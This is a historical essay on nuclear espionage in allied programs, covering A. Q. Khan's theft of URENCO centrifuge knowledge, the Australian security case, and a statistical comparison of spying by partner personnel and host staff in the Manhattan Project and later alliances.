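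The cause is much clearer in the Australian case than in the British one. The Americans had specific evidence of leaks from a particular department, and the ban followed within months. They also wanted something Australia could provide, a secret service. Chifley was reluctant to create one, but the ban threatened the rocket range that Britain and Australia were jointly building at Woomera, because Britain could not pass on technology that contained American secrets. On 16 March 1949 he set up the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), with help from MI5. The Americans gradually resumed sharing over the next few years.

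Britain had no comparable way to regain access in 1946. A better security service would not have changed how close Britain's reactors were to the Soviet Union or lifted the ban on sharing industrial information, which only Congress could do. The American threat to Australia was also easier to carry out, because the United States depended on Australia for much less than it did on Britain.

It is harder to say how many leaks the Australian ban prevented. The documents that caused the alarm had reached Moscow years earlier, and Australia never prosecuted the main suspects, partly because a trial might have exposed Venona. But the ban did leave Australia with ASIO, which could investigate Australian officials and deal with Soviet ones. In 1954 it arranged Vladimir Petrov's defection.

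## Leaks through a subcontractor: A. Q. Khan and URENCO

Australia's leaks came from a government department, but A. Q. Khan, the best-known leaker in URENCO, worked for a private Dutch firm. URENCO was the enrichment partnership of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The British and West German governments seem to have learned about Khan mainly from the press, more than three years after he had gone home to Pakistan.

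### The partnership, its treaty and its machines

URENCO enriches uranium for nuclear power plants. Its three founding countries were all developing gas centrifuges in the 1960s, and they joined forces partly to depend less on American fuel. Each took part through an industrial partner. The Dutch partner, Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), ran a plant at Almelo, near the German border, and relied on other Dutch firms for some of its research and parts. Boer, van der Keur and colleagues (2004), in *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, point out that centrifuges use much less electricity than gaseous diffusion and that companies can build a centrifuge plant in modules. The same features would appeal to a government that wants a small secret plant. *Part 1*, a summary of a British government file on the Khan case, notes that in the 1960s the United States insisted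 that its allies classify the technology, partly for fear that a foreigner might obtain the designs. The Dutch government classified it in March 1961.

The three governments set up their collaboration in 1970 with the Treaty of Almelo. It was supervised by a joint committee of their officials, which met about four times a year. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, described the security rules to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1979). The governments had agreed on minimum standards, but each was responsible for applying them in its own country. Citizens of a fourth country could see confidential information only if the joint committee expressly agreed. A government also had to report any apparent breach of security to the committee. On paper, these rules were much stricter than those of the Quebec Agreement.

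A gas centrifuge is a thin cylinder, called a rotor, that spins very fast in a vacuum. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into it. Molecules containing uranium-238 collect near the wall because they are slightly heavier than those containing uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. A slow circulation along the length of the rotor multiplies the difference, and scoops draw off enriched gas at one end and depleted gas at the other. In an ideal rotor, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is higher at the center than at the wall by a factor of e^(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in molar mass, v the speed of the wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, the factor is about 1.10 if the wall moves at 400 meters per second and about 1.16 at 500. Because one machine enriches the gas only slightly, a plant passes it through a long series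 of them, called a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Faster rotors separate the isotopes better but must be strong enough not to burst, so designers hire metallurgists to help develop them.

### The subcontractor problem

Access to a document is often decided by a manager in a private firm, several steps below the governments bound by the treaty. In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Economic Affairs was responsible for the security of the centrifuge project. UCN carried out the project and gave research contracts to FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam owned by the Stork group. In May 1972 FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist from Pakistan.

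Khan was not a citizen of any member state, so Britain and West Germany should have had to agree before he saw anything confidential. This rule could work only if FDO reported him and the ministry then told the joint committee. FDO had little reason to report him, because it gained from putting a capable metallurgist to work at once, while others would bear most of the harm from a leak.

Lamont said that the Dutch never asked the committee to approve Khan and did not tell it when he left for Pakistan. Britain and West Germany had no chance to ask about him, while the Americans had at least received a list with Fuchs's name on it and could have asked.

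### What Khan could see

Khan was born in Bhopal in 1936 and emigrated to Pakistan in 1952. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he had lived in Europe since 1961, taken a degree at Delft and just finished a doctorate at Leuven in Belgium. The ministry decided how sensitive his job was, and that decision determined how thoroughly the Dutch security service, the BVD, investigated him. A report by the intelligence committee of the Dutch lower house, *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (Tweede Kamer, 1979), describes the inquiry as a simple administrative check that found nothing against him. The Dutch also asked the Belgian security service, which had nothing either.

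A more thorough inquiry in 1972 would probably have cleared him too. The British file contains no sign that he took the job to spy. His nationality was known, but it may not have worried anyone, since officials may not yet have seen Pakistan as likely to seek the bomb. According to the file, security vetting also had a different purpose from controls on the spread of nuclear weapons, so someone who could be trusted with Dutch defense secrets might still be the wrong person to teach how to build a centrifuge.

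The greater failure came later, when Khan's work went beyond the job for which the BVD had vetted him. According to one account in the British file, the work involved papers classified up to secret, but Khan was cleared only for "restricted", the lowest grade, and a misunderstanding let him see the secret papers. Elsewhere, *Part 1* states that he had a secret clearance. Either way, someone should have told the joint committee, and a security officer had to retire for not doing so.

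Khan visited the Almelo plant within a week of starting work. Laufer writes that he had no official clearance for such visits but made many with his employers' consent. In late 1974, UCN brought him to Almelo for 16 days to translate papers on German-designed centrifuges. He also spent several days in a part of the site known as the "brain box", where someone saw him carrying a writing pad.

Khan had already offered his services to Pakistan when he began work on the German papers. India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to volunteer. His clearance, like Nunn May's, was based on an inquiry made before the events that bore on his loyalty.

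Khan could also study documents at home. When FDO needed manufacturing reports in English, he offered to have his wife translate them, and FDO agreed and gave him the papers. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a Dutch radio investigation, took this account from an unpublished government report, according to which some of the papers were classified as confidential. The FDO official who later listed the translated reports was both head of personnel and security inspector.

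### Warnings and departure

In August 1975 a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Around the same time, people noticed Khan asking suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that plant officials also caught him reading secret documents he had not been assigned to translate. In October FDO moved him to other work at the urging of a security officer from the Ministry of Economic Affairs.

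The BVD made a second inquiry. According to Time, Khan's neighbors said that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often came to his house. The BVD did not establish that he had obtained vital information. On 15 December he left for Pakistan, officially on leave, and did not return to his job. Laufer writes that he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

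Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, later said that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and that Khan's side had offered him free tickets to Pakistan more than once. Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an interior ministry memo, accepts that Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing seemed to happen, he called again.

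In 1976 Veerman raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only in general terms, because the supervisor got on well with Khan. That September, when it was clear that Khan would not return, Veerman gave the parent company's management a detailed account in the presence of a BVD officer.

The government's 1979 inquiry treated this meeting as Veerman's first warning, but he told the police in 1980 that he had informed his superiors while Khan still worked there. The anonymous calls partly support his account, since Khan stayed until mid-December 1975 and at least the first call probably came before that. But the ministry could not establish whether Veerman had named Khan, and an anonymous tip to a secretary would have been easy to ignore if it was vague.

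In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. According to a 1979 BVD report, Veerman said a director repeatedly asked him for the letter and thought it would be better to burn it, because it could endanger the firm if the police got it. Veerman kept the letter. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the BVD. In 2020, however, the Dutch authority for whistleblowers concluded that it probably was connected with his reports, and recognized him as a whistleblower.

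An employee who spots a spy at a subcontractor usually reports it to the subcontractor, which may lose its contracts if the report is true. Veerman had no easy way to reach URENCO's partners, and he may not have known that a joint committee existed.

### When the partners found out

In April 1979 Britain asked for a full report to the joint committee on the allegations about Khan then appearing in the press. The Dutch gave an interim account in June and sent London a confidential full report in October. Lamont told Parliament that Britain had received no satisfactory explanation for the delay. The Labour member Tam Dalyell suspected that some Dutch officials had kept quiet out of embarrassment, but he had no proof. Some of them may also have failed to see how much the breach mattered.

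Pieter Hein Donner, the Dutch justice minister, defended the authorities' caution when parliament debated the affair in January 2006, according to Tweede Kamer. He said that prosecutors could not act on suspicion alone in 1975, and that the evidence became stronger only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project came to light. This is a reasonable defense of the decision not to prosecute, but the treaty required the Dutch to report an apparent breach, and they had already been suspicious enough to take Khan off the centrifuge work.

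Dalyell argued that an early warning would have helped Britain stop Pakistan from buying equipment. British officials restricted exports of certain inverters in late 1978, before they knew the facts about Khan, so they might well have acted sooner if they had been given his name. Dutch experience suggests that a warning alone would not have been enough. According to US Embassy The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980), the Dutch firm Van Doorne supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges in 1976 and kept exporting tubes despite spoken and written government warnings. Steel tubing did not generally need an export license.

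### The Dutch inquiry and the designs

A working group of Dutch officials investigated the case in 1979. The intelligence committee of the lower house would have preferred independent outsiders because officials were looking for mistakes made by other officials, a concern that proved partly justified.

According to Hansard (1980), the government sent parliament a version of the report on 29 February 1980 and expressed deep regret. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes its main findings. The working group could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or given them to a foreign power. It thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time as a result.

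In the secret version of their report, the officials wrote that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO and might have seen drawings of the 4-M, the most modern Dutch centrifuge in 1979. Members of parliament did not see what the officials had written about the 4-M. VPRO obtained the secret version and broadcast its contents in January 2005, and the government released the main text that November. An appendix lists the tasks FDO had given Khan, which included translating reports on the 4-M, studying metals for it and testing welds in the pipes of its cascade.

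The trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* had reported days before the broadcast that know-how from the 4-M had reached Pakistan. *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), an account of that article by the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, notes that Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, has a rotor in four segments, like the 4-M. Laufer's chronology instead traces the P-1 to the German G-1. Khan's network later sold the P-1 to Iran and Libya, and an official involved in the Iranian and Libyan investigations told *Nuclear Fuel* that the German attribution was a mistake and that the design's "finger prints" were Dutch.

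| Design | Origin | Evidence linking it to Khan or Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| CNOR and SNOR | Dutch | *Nuclear Fuel* included them among the designs that reached Pakistan |
| 4-M | Dutch | FDO's list of Khan's tasks, and its resemblance to the P-1 |
| G-1 | German | Khan translated papers on it, but its link to the P-1 is disputed |
| G-2 | German | Khan translated papers on it, and Laufer describes Pakistan's later P-2 as an adaptation of it |

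It is less clear whether Khan took blueprints or mostly reconstructed what he had seen from memory. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Dutch economics minister, told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints and that no Dutch ones had turned up in his network. He pointed out that Khan later wrote to former colleagues for missing details, though Khan would also have done that if he had an incomplete set of drawings. In 2004 another Dutch minister had written that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen blueprints. Khan had access to papers at work and at home for months, so he could easily have copied some of them.

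Brinkhorst also argued that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s. The Dutch classification order of 1961 contradicts this.

### The trial and the CIA

On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. According to Stop Wapenhandel, the charges concerned two letters in which he asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, so the court did not have to decide what he had taken in 1975. An appeals court overturned the conviction (in 1985, according to Laufer) because prosecutors had sent the summons to an address where Khan was not living. Donner said the reversal did not affect the substance of the judgment. Prosecutors did not prosecute him again because Pakistan would not extradite him and a second summons might fail in the same way.

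Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, offered another explanation. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports his claim that Dutch authorities held off acting against Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about what he was doing. The US State Department declined to comment, according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

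The Dutch government disputed the claim. Donner said a transcript of the interview showed that Lubbers was only speculating, and that intelligence services did not normally call on economics ministers. The second point is weak, because Lubbers's ministry was in charge of the project's security and its own officer had pushed for Khan's removal. But Lubbers had a motive to share the blame for what had happened under him. The interior minister, Johan Remkes, said the security service knew of no American request to let Khan go. He confirmed that it had been in contact with foreign services about the case, but would not say whether the CIA was one of them.

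The claim is plausible but unproven, and a court file that might have helped settle it has disappeared, probably through routine destruction. If Lubbers was right about 1975, the United States knew about a breach in URENCO years before two of the consortium's three member countries did.

### The German specialists and Iraq

URENCO lost designs again in the late 1980s, this time through three Germans. Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab had worked on centrifuges at MAN Technologie, a contractor for the German side of the partnership. In 1988 a German company selling machine tools to Iraq put Stemmler and Busse in touch with the Iraqi centrifuge team, and Stemmler brought drawings of early German designs. Schaab joined them in 1989. He supplied drawings of the TC-11, a more advanced URENCO machine, and his firm sold Iraq carbon-fiber rotor tubes.

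With this help, Iraqi engineers had a test centrifuge running in 1990, but the Gulf War ended the program before they could build a working plant. International inspectors learned the full extent of the help only after a senior Iraqi official defected in 1995. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

The treaty's rule on outsiders would not have stopped these men, because they were citizens of a member state and entitled to do the work. They seem to have acted for money, which no check on their nationality or politics would have revealed. They could give Iraq drawings, and Iraq could also hire them to show its engineers how to assemble and balance a rotor.

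### Whether three-nation membership caused the leaks

A purely Dutch program would probably have hired Khan too. A Dutch firm recruited him, a Dutch ministry set his clearance level, and a Dutch service checked him. None of this depended on Britain or West Germany. Khan had a Delft degree and skills that FDO would also have needed for a national centrifuge.

On paper, Dutch membership in URENCO may have made Khan's access less likely, because the treaty gave Britain and West Germany the right to object to a Pakistani employee. A national program would have had no foreign partners with that right. The safeguard failed because no one in the Netherlands used it.

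But the partnership increased what Khan could take. The partners had to read one another's documents, and translating them gave Khan, a metallurgist, a reason to study papers well outside his own research. A purely Dutch program would have had few German designs at Almelo for him to translate, and probably less need to put Dutch reports into English. The German designs are the clearest loss caused by the partnership, since FDO's staff would not have seen them if the German program had shared nothing with the Dutch.

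Khan therefore counts as partner personnel for the German designs, since West Germany was the host and he got access through another member's firm. He doesn't count as partner personnel for Dutch designs like the 4-M, because the Netherlands was the host and he worked for one of its own contractors. Listing him simply as a spy from a partner state overstates how much his case supports the argument against adding members.

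The Iraqi case supports that argument less. A purely German program would also have employed Stemmler, Busse and Schaab, and they could have sold its designs. Germany's membership in URENCO mattered mainly because the three men may have had access to work that the three countries had done together, so the leak also harmed the Dutch and British.

The partnership probably slowed the response to Khan. Dutch officials had a reason to play down the breach, because admitting it would have meant explaining to two allies why they had ignored a treaty rule. A government that finds a leak in its own program may also want to hide it, but the officials responsible for limiting the damage are more likely to hear of it.

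### What changed afterward

In June 1979 the three governments asked URENCO to review security at all three industrial partners. The joint committee decided in September that its rules were adequate in principle and that the problem was how members applied them. This was largely correct, because following the existing rules would have kept Khan out. The committee arranged closer monitoring, with regular reports from each country's security authorities, and asked experts to study detailed improvements. But each government still policed its own contractors, so the committee depended on members to report their own failures.

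According to Hansard, the Dutch also planned to add printed matter and other technical documents to the list of items under export control. This could help stop a supplier from mailing drawings abroad, but it would do little about someone who has memorized them.

Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that security at URENCO had improved greatly since 1979. He gave few details, and the sales to Iraq took place after the joint committee's reforms. No comparable leak by URENCO personnel appears to have become public since then. That is some evidence of improvement, but not very strong, because the partners took more than three years to learn about Khan and inspectors took about six to uncover everything Schaab had sold.

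URENCO and its governments have since let centrifuge plants in the United States and France use the technology on what the industry calls a black-box basis, meaning that the plants' operators run the machines without access to their design. Another country can then produce enriched uranium without many more people learning how to build a centrifuge. The arrangement does not prevent leaks by the manufacturer's own staff, such as the specialists who went to Iraq.

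## Whether partner personnel spy more than the host's own staff

Fuchs, May and Maclean got their access through a partner government, and Khan saw German designs through a partner's contractor. These four famous cases are not enough to show that partner personnel are less loyal than the host's own staff. That comparison also requires knowing how many of the host's staff spied, and how many people in each group had a similar opportunity.

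The wartime atomic program is probably the best test, because historians can compare confessions, the Venona decrypts and notes from Soviet intelligence files. Even there, the answer depends heavily on who is counted.

### The known Soviet sources

Much of the table below comes from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, in which Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, discusses the spies one by one. The spies worked for two rival Soviet agencies, the GRU (military intelligence) and the state security service later called the KGB.

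| Source | Nationality | Employer | Site | Group | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | British, born in Germany | British Mission | New York, Los Alamos | Partner | Firm |
| Alan Nunn May | British | British atomic project | Montreal | Partner | Firm |
| Theodore Hall | American | Los Alamos laboratory | Los Alamos | Host | Firm |
| David Greenglass | American | US Army | Los Alamos | Host | Firm |
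| Oscar Seborer | American | US Army | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Host | Firm, but what he passed is unclear |
| George Koval | American | US Army | Oak Ridge, Ohio | Host | Firm |
| Clarence Hiskey | American | Columbia, University of Chicago | New York, Chicago | Host | Firm |
| Russell McNutt | American | Kellex | New York | Host | Firm |
| Bruno Pontecorvo | Italian | British atomic project | Montreal | Partner | Doubtful |
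| Joseph Weinberg | American | University of California | Berkeley | Host | Doubtful |
| Martin Kamen | American | University of California | Berkeley | Host | Doubtful |
| John Cairncross | British | A British minister's office | London | Britain's own program | Firm |
| Melita Norwood | British | A metals research association | London | Britain's own program | Firm |

The table leaves out Maclean, whose atomic work began only in 1947, and couriers and recruiters such as Harry Gold, who had no access of their own. Cairncross and Norwood worked in Britain for British employers, so they were host staff with respect to British secrets. That leaves eight firm cases in the joint program, of which two were partner personnel and six were the host's own staff.

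Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and went to Los Alamos as a junior physicist. On leave in the fall of 1944, he sought out Soviet intelligence and volunteered. Greenglass was a machinist whom the Army drafted and happened to send to Los Alamos, where he made models of the explosive lenses for the plutonium bomb. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet network in New York, recruited him with the help of Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Rosenberg also urged McNutt, an engineer, to seek a job at Kellex. Soviet officers wanted McNutt to move to Oak Ridge, but he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and refused to leave.

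Koval's case suggests that a host can misjudge its own citizens as badly as a partner's. He was born in the United States, but his family moved to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, joined the GRU and returned under his own name. When the Army drafted him, he hid the degree and did well on its technical tests. The Army assigned him to radiation safety work at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio.

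Seborer, another soldier with technical training, went unnoticed the longest. According to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes 2019), the FBI first heard of his spying from an informant in 1954, three years after he had left the country. A lawyer who had handled him told the informant that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But according to a 1947 Soviet message, the group he belonged to had hardly been used. The Soviet Union gave him a medal in 1964, so he probably passed on something of value.

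All eight had communist ties, so political commitment seems a better guide to who spied on this program than which government had hired them. Whether partner personnel were more likely to spy than the host's own staff then depends partly on whether the partners' vetting let in more committed communists than the host's did.

### Dividing by the number of people with access

Los Alamos is the fairest place to compare partner personnel with the host's own staff, because both groups lived under the same security rules. OSTI's *Los Alamos* describes it as the most secure site in the Manhattan Project, with censored mail and limits on travel.

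The size of the British group is uncertain. Fakley lists 19 members, or 21 with the two consultants. Piccolo also gives a total of 19, but the British nationals and refugees she mentions add up to 22. The publisher's description of Ferenc Szasz's book *British scientists and the Manhattan Project* refers to two dozen scientists. With one known spy, Fuchs, the rate is between 1 in 19 and 1 in 24, or roughly 4 to 5 percent.

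Hall, Greenglass and Seborer are the three known spies among the host's staff at Los Alamos. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973) puts the total population there at 5,675 at the end of 1944 and about 8,200 in 1945. The Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of soldiers with technical skills, had 1,823 men by October 1945. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates from an employment graph that contractors at Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. The number of American scientists is harder to establish, so the last row uses 500 as a round figure.

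| Host group at Los Alamos | Known spies | Host rate | British rate divided by host rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents, 1945 (about 8,200) | 3 | 1 in 2,700 | 114 to 144 |
| All residents, end of 1944 (5,675) | 3 | 1 in 1,900 | 79 to 100 |
| Contractors' staff and technical soldiers (about 3,800) | 3 | 1 in 1,300 | 53 to 67 |
| Scientists (about 500) | 1 | 1 in 500 | 21 to 26 |

The figures for all residents are unfair to the British because they include children, cooks and military policemen. Comparing scientists with scientists is much better. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, explain that the scientific staff considered free communication within the laboratory indispensable, so a junior physicist like Hall could learn much of what Fuchs learned. But this comparison leaves out Greenglass and Seborer, who also leaked secrets. Among senior scientists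 alone, there are no known American spies, so one cannot calculate a ratio.

The British rate depends just as much on who is counted. None of the 35 or so British scientists at Berkeley appears among the firm cases. Adding them to the 19 at Los Alamos lowers the British rate to 1 in 54, about nine times the rate for American scientists. Montreal had perhaps 300 staff at its peak. Adding all of them, and counting May as a second case, brings the rate for partner personnel to about 1 in 180, less than three times the American scientists' rate. This last comparison favors the partners because many of the Montreal staff were technicians and other support workers, while the American rate covers only scientists.

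Using the whole Manhattan Project as the denominator would be worse, because most of the people who worked on it could have told the Soviets little. Wellerstein gives 125,310 employees at the peak and estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The six known host spies come to about 1 in 21,000 of the peak workforce, or 1 in 81,000 of everyone who had worked on it.

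These figures are shares of each group, not yearly leak rates. If people stayed a year and a half on average, 1 in 19 works out to about 3.5 percent a year and 1 in 500 to about 0.13 percent. The ratio between the groups doesn't change if their average stays were equally long.

### How little one case can show

The known rate of spying in the British Mission is weak evidence about British scientists in general because it depends so heavily on one man, Fuchs. If MI5 had kept him in Britain, the rate would have been zero, and one could have argued that partner personnel were more loyal than Americans. Discovering one more spy among the Mission's members would have doubled the rate.

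With one spy among 19 people, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate of spying runs from about 1 in 750 to 1 in 4. For one spy among 500 American scientists, it runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, which overlaps considerably with the first range.

If all 519 scientists were equally likely to spy and two of them did, the chance that at least one of the two was British would be 1 − (500/519 × 499/518), or about 7 percent. The presence of a British spy is therefore only weak evidence that the groups differed in loyalty. The calculation also exaggerates that evidence, because people study the British Mission mainly because Fuchs was in it. Someone who had picked the British team at Berkeley would have found no spies.

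How much one case should change an estimate depends on the earlier estimate and how much confidence it deserved. Suppose a person first guessed that 1 in 500 British scientists was a spy too, and trusted that guess as much as a record of one spy among 500 people. Adding the 19 British scientists, including Fuchs, would give two spies among 519 people, or about 1 in 260. That is roughly double the first guess, whereas the raw ratio implies a 26-fold difference. A partner rate two or three times the host's seems a more sensible reading of the Los Alamos evidence than the raw ratio, though equal rates are also quite possible.

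A count of spies also doesn't measure how much harm each one did. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging spy of its wartime years, so Britain's one spy may have done more harm than the three Americans.

### NATO and the Five Eyes

Later alliances have produced more cases of spying by both partner personnel and the host's own staff. Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels from 1977 and passed documents, including NATO's assessment of Warsaw Pact forces, to East Germany. NATO paid him but relied on West Germany for his security clearance, so from an American point of view he was partner personnel.

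The case of Herman Simm supports the argument against adding members more strongly. He ran security at Estonia's defense ministry and was already working for Russian intelligence when Estonia joined NATO in 2004, so the enlargement gave an existing spy access to the alliance's secrets. His office also handled clearances for Estonians who would see NATO documents, which meant other members were relying on vetting by a department under a Russian agent. Estonia arrested him in 2008.

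The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2007 Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to sell secrets. He sold them until Canada arrested him in January 2012. Because he could use a computer network that the five countries shared, he could sell the other four countries' secrets as well as Canada's.

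Americans have also leaked their allies' secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave a large collection of files to journalists in 2013. British police seized some of the files at Heathrow from a man carrying them for one of the journalists. The British government told a court that the seized files included about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023, including details of allied special forces in Ukraine. Neither man seems to have meant to help another state, so these were leaks rather than espionage.

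From Britain's point of view, Snowden was partner personnel. He got access to British secrets through an American agency and its contractor, and Britain had no say in his clearance. Well over a million people held American top secret clearances at the time, far more than in any of the smaller partner countries. An ally that shares secrets with the United States therefore exposes them to many more people than one that shares with Canada, even if an American is no more likely to leak than a Canadian.

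These five cases cannot show whether partner personnel spy at a higher rate than the host's own staff, because they are the ones that became famous and governments do not publish how many people could use the shared networks.

### What databases of American spies suggest

The Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) maintains the US defense department's database of Americans who have spied. According to beSpacific, the database contained 173 people in March 2008, most of them drawn from open sources. PERSEREC found that Americans who had spied since 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized citizens and to have foreign attachments, connections and ties. They were therefore more likely to act from divided loyalties.

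The motives of known spies also changed. The Washington Times (2008) reported that 17 of the 37 known spies since 1990 acted solely or mainly from ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause, and ten for money. Before 1990, money was the main motive for 77 and ideology for 22. According to the report, the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend.

The Federation of American Scientists noted that 65 percent of American spies were still native-born. Whether naturalized citizens spied at a higher rate depends on their share of the people with access to secrets. If they made up all of the remaining 35 percent of spies but only 5 percent of those with access, their rate was about ten times that of native-born citizens. If they were instead 20 percent of those with access, their rate was about twice as high.

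The Cato Institute (2021) calculated rates as well as counts. It identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born and 12 were of unknown origin. It put the yearly chance of being an identified spy at about 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people, a sixfold difference. But 890 spies over 30 years at 1 in 2.2 million a year implies a foreign-born population of about 65 million, roughly twice the average number who lived in the country. Using the resident population instead would widen the gap.

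Neither database measures espionage by partner personnel. A naturalized American working for the Defense Department, for example, is host staff. The Cato Institute calculated its rates by dividing by everyone in the country, most of whom have no secrets to give away, and it included commercial espionage against private firms. Some people may also move to the United States to steal secrets, whereas a seconded scientist comes because his government chose him.

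A tie to an ally is also different from a tie to the state that receives the secrets. A British physicist's loyalty to Britain gave him no reason to help Moscow, though the French scientists at Montreal passed secrets to France out of loyalty. The databases give a host reason to ask about a person's ties to rivals and to countries outside the program, but little reason to distrust someone merely because an ally employs him.

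### Counting only the spies who were caught

In 1950, the public knew of two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs from the British mission and Greenglass from the American staff. The Venona decrypts released in 1995 exposed Hall, and Klehr and Haynes identified Seborer in 2019. Both were also American staff, so the partner share of known spies there has fallen from half to one in four.

The authorities at the time did not realize how much they had missed. In August 1950 the Armed Forces Security Agency, which then ran Venona, reported that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring (AFSA 1950). The report named Hall, who was still free, but did not mention Seborer or Koval.

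Fuchs may have been easier to identify because he belonged to a small group. Haynes explains that few senior scientists had worked first in New York and then at Los Alamos, which narrowed the search quickly. A clue pointing to an Army technician would have fit many more people. Luck also mattered. Greenglass was exposed mainly because Soviet intelligence had sent Gold to collect material from both him and Fuchs, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass after he was caught.

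The observed ratio between the two groups' spying rates equals the true ratio multiplied by the chance of detecting a partner's spy and divided by the chance of detecting a host's. If investigators were twice as likely to find a British spy as an American one, the true ratio for scientists would be 13 rather than 26. But differences in detection are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 1 in 19 American scientists had spied, there would have been about 26 spies among 500 of them, and only Hall has been identified. In 1947 Soviet state security complained that it had few atomic sources left, and the three it named as having changed jobs were Hall, Greenglass and a man who was almost certainly Seborer. It would probably not have been so short of sources if it had recruited dozens of scientists at Los Alamos. Historians know very little about the GRU's operations, so it might have had others.

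Some detection efforts focused on the host's own staff. During the war, the FBI and the Army watched American scientists at Berkeley and Chicago but mostly left British ones alone. They saw Hiskey meet a GRU officer, overheard Weinberg offering to help the Soviet Union, and followed Kamen to lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer. Kamen later testified that they had discussed only nuclear medicine. The Army sent Hiskey to a post in rural Canada, and Weinberg and Kamen lost their places in the project. Similar surveillance of the British might have found more partner spies, or more innocent people with Soviet contacts.

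Haynes points out that counterintelligence officers usually care more about stopping a loss than about winning a conviction. A database built on public sources can easily miss cases that end in a quiet transfer. It could miss partner spies in particular, because a government that suspects one of its seconded staff can call him home and give the host some other reason.

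## How much a leak helps the state that receives it

The risk from a leak is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Counts of spies don't measure this risk because they treat every leaker alike. If a partner has a 1 percent chance of leaking something that saves a rival two years, the program's lead shrinks by 0.24 months on average. A 10 percent chance of leaking something that saves the rival a month shrinks it by only 0.1 months.

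The harm from a leak depends heavily on how much work the receiving state still has to do. A bare fact, such as that an atomic bomb works, leaves almost all of the work. A design shows engineers what to build but not how to build it well. Tacit knowledge, such as the knack of balancing a centrifuge rotor, is skill learned by practice that documents do not convey, so a state usually has to hire someone who has it or develop it through its own failures. A finished product that the state can copy leaves very little work. No atomic secret was of this last kind, because stealing a bomb would have given the state only that one bomb.

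### What the spies gave the Soviet bomb program

The Soviet government learned early that a bomb was feasible but at first did little about it. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report, a British study which concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), explains that the German army was then advancing on Moscow, and that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. By Holloway's estimate, the project still had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority only after Hiroshima had shown publicly that it worked.

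Some American scientists argued in the late 1940s that the only real secret was that an atomic bomb could be built, and that the United States had given it away by using one. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, contrasts their argument with that of Groves and other well-informed generals, who thought that a newcomer would have to reinvent countless industrial tricks. The generals hoped that secrecy would make building a bomb slower and more expensive for other countries, even if it could not stop them. On this view, a leak can do serious harm even if the rival would have succeeded anyway.

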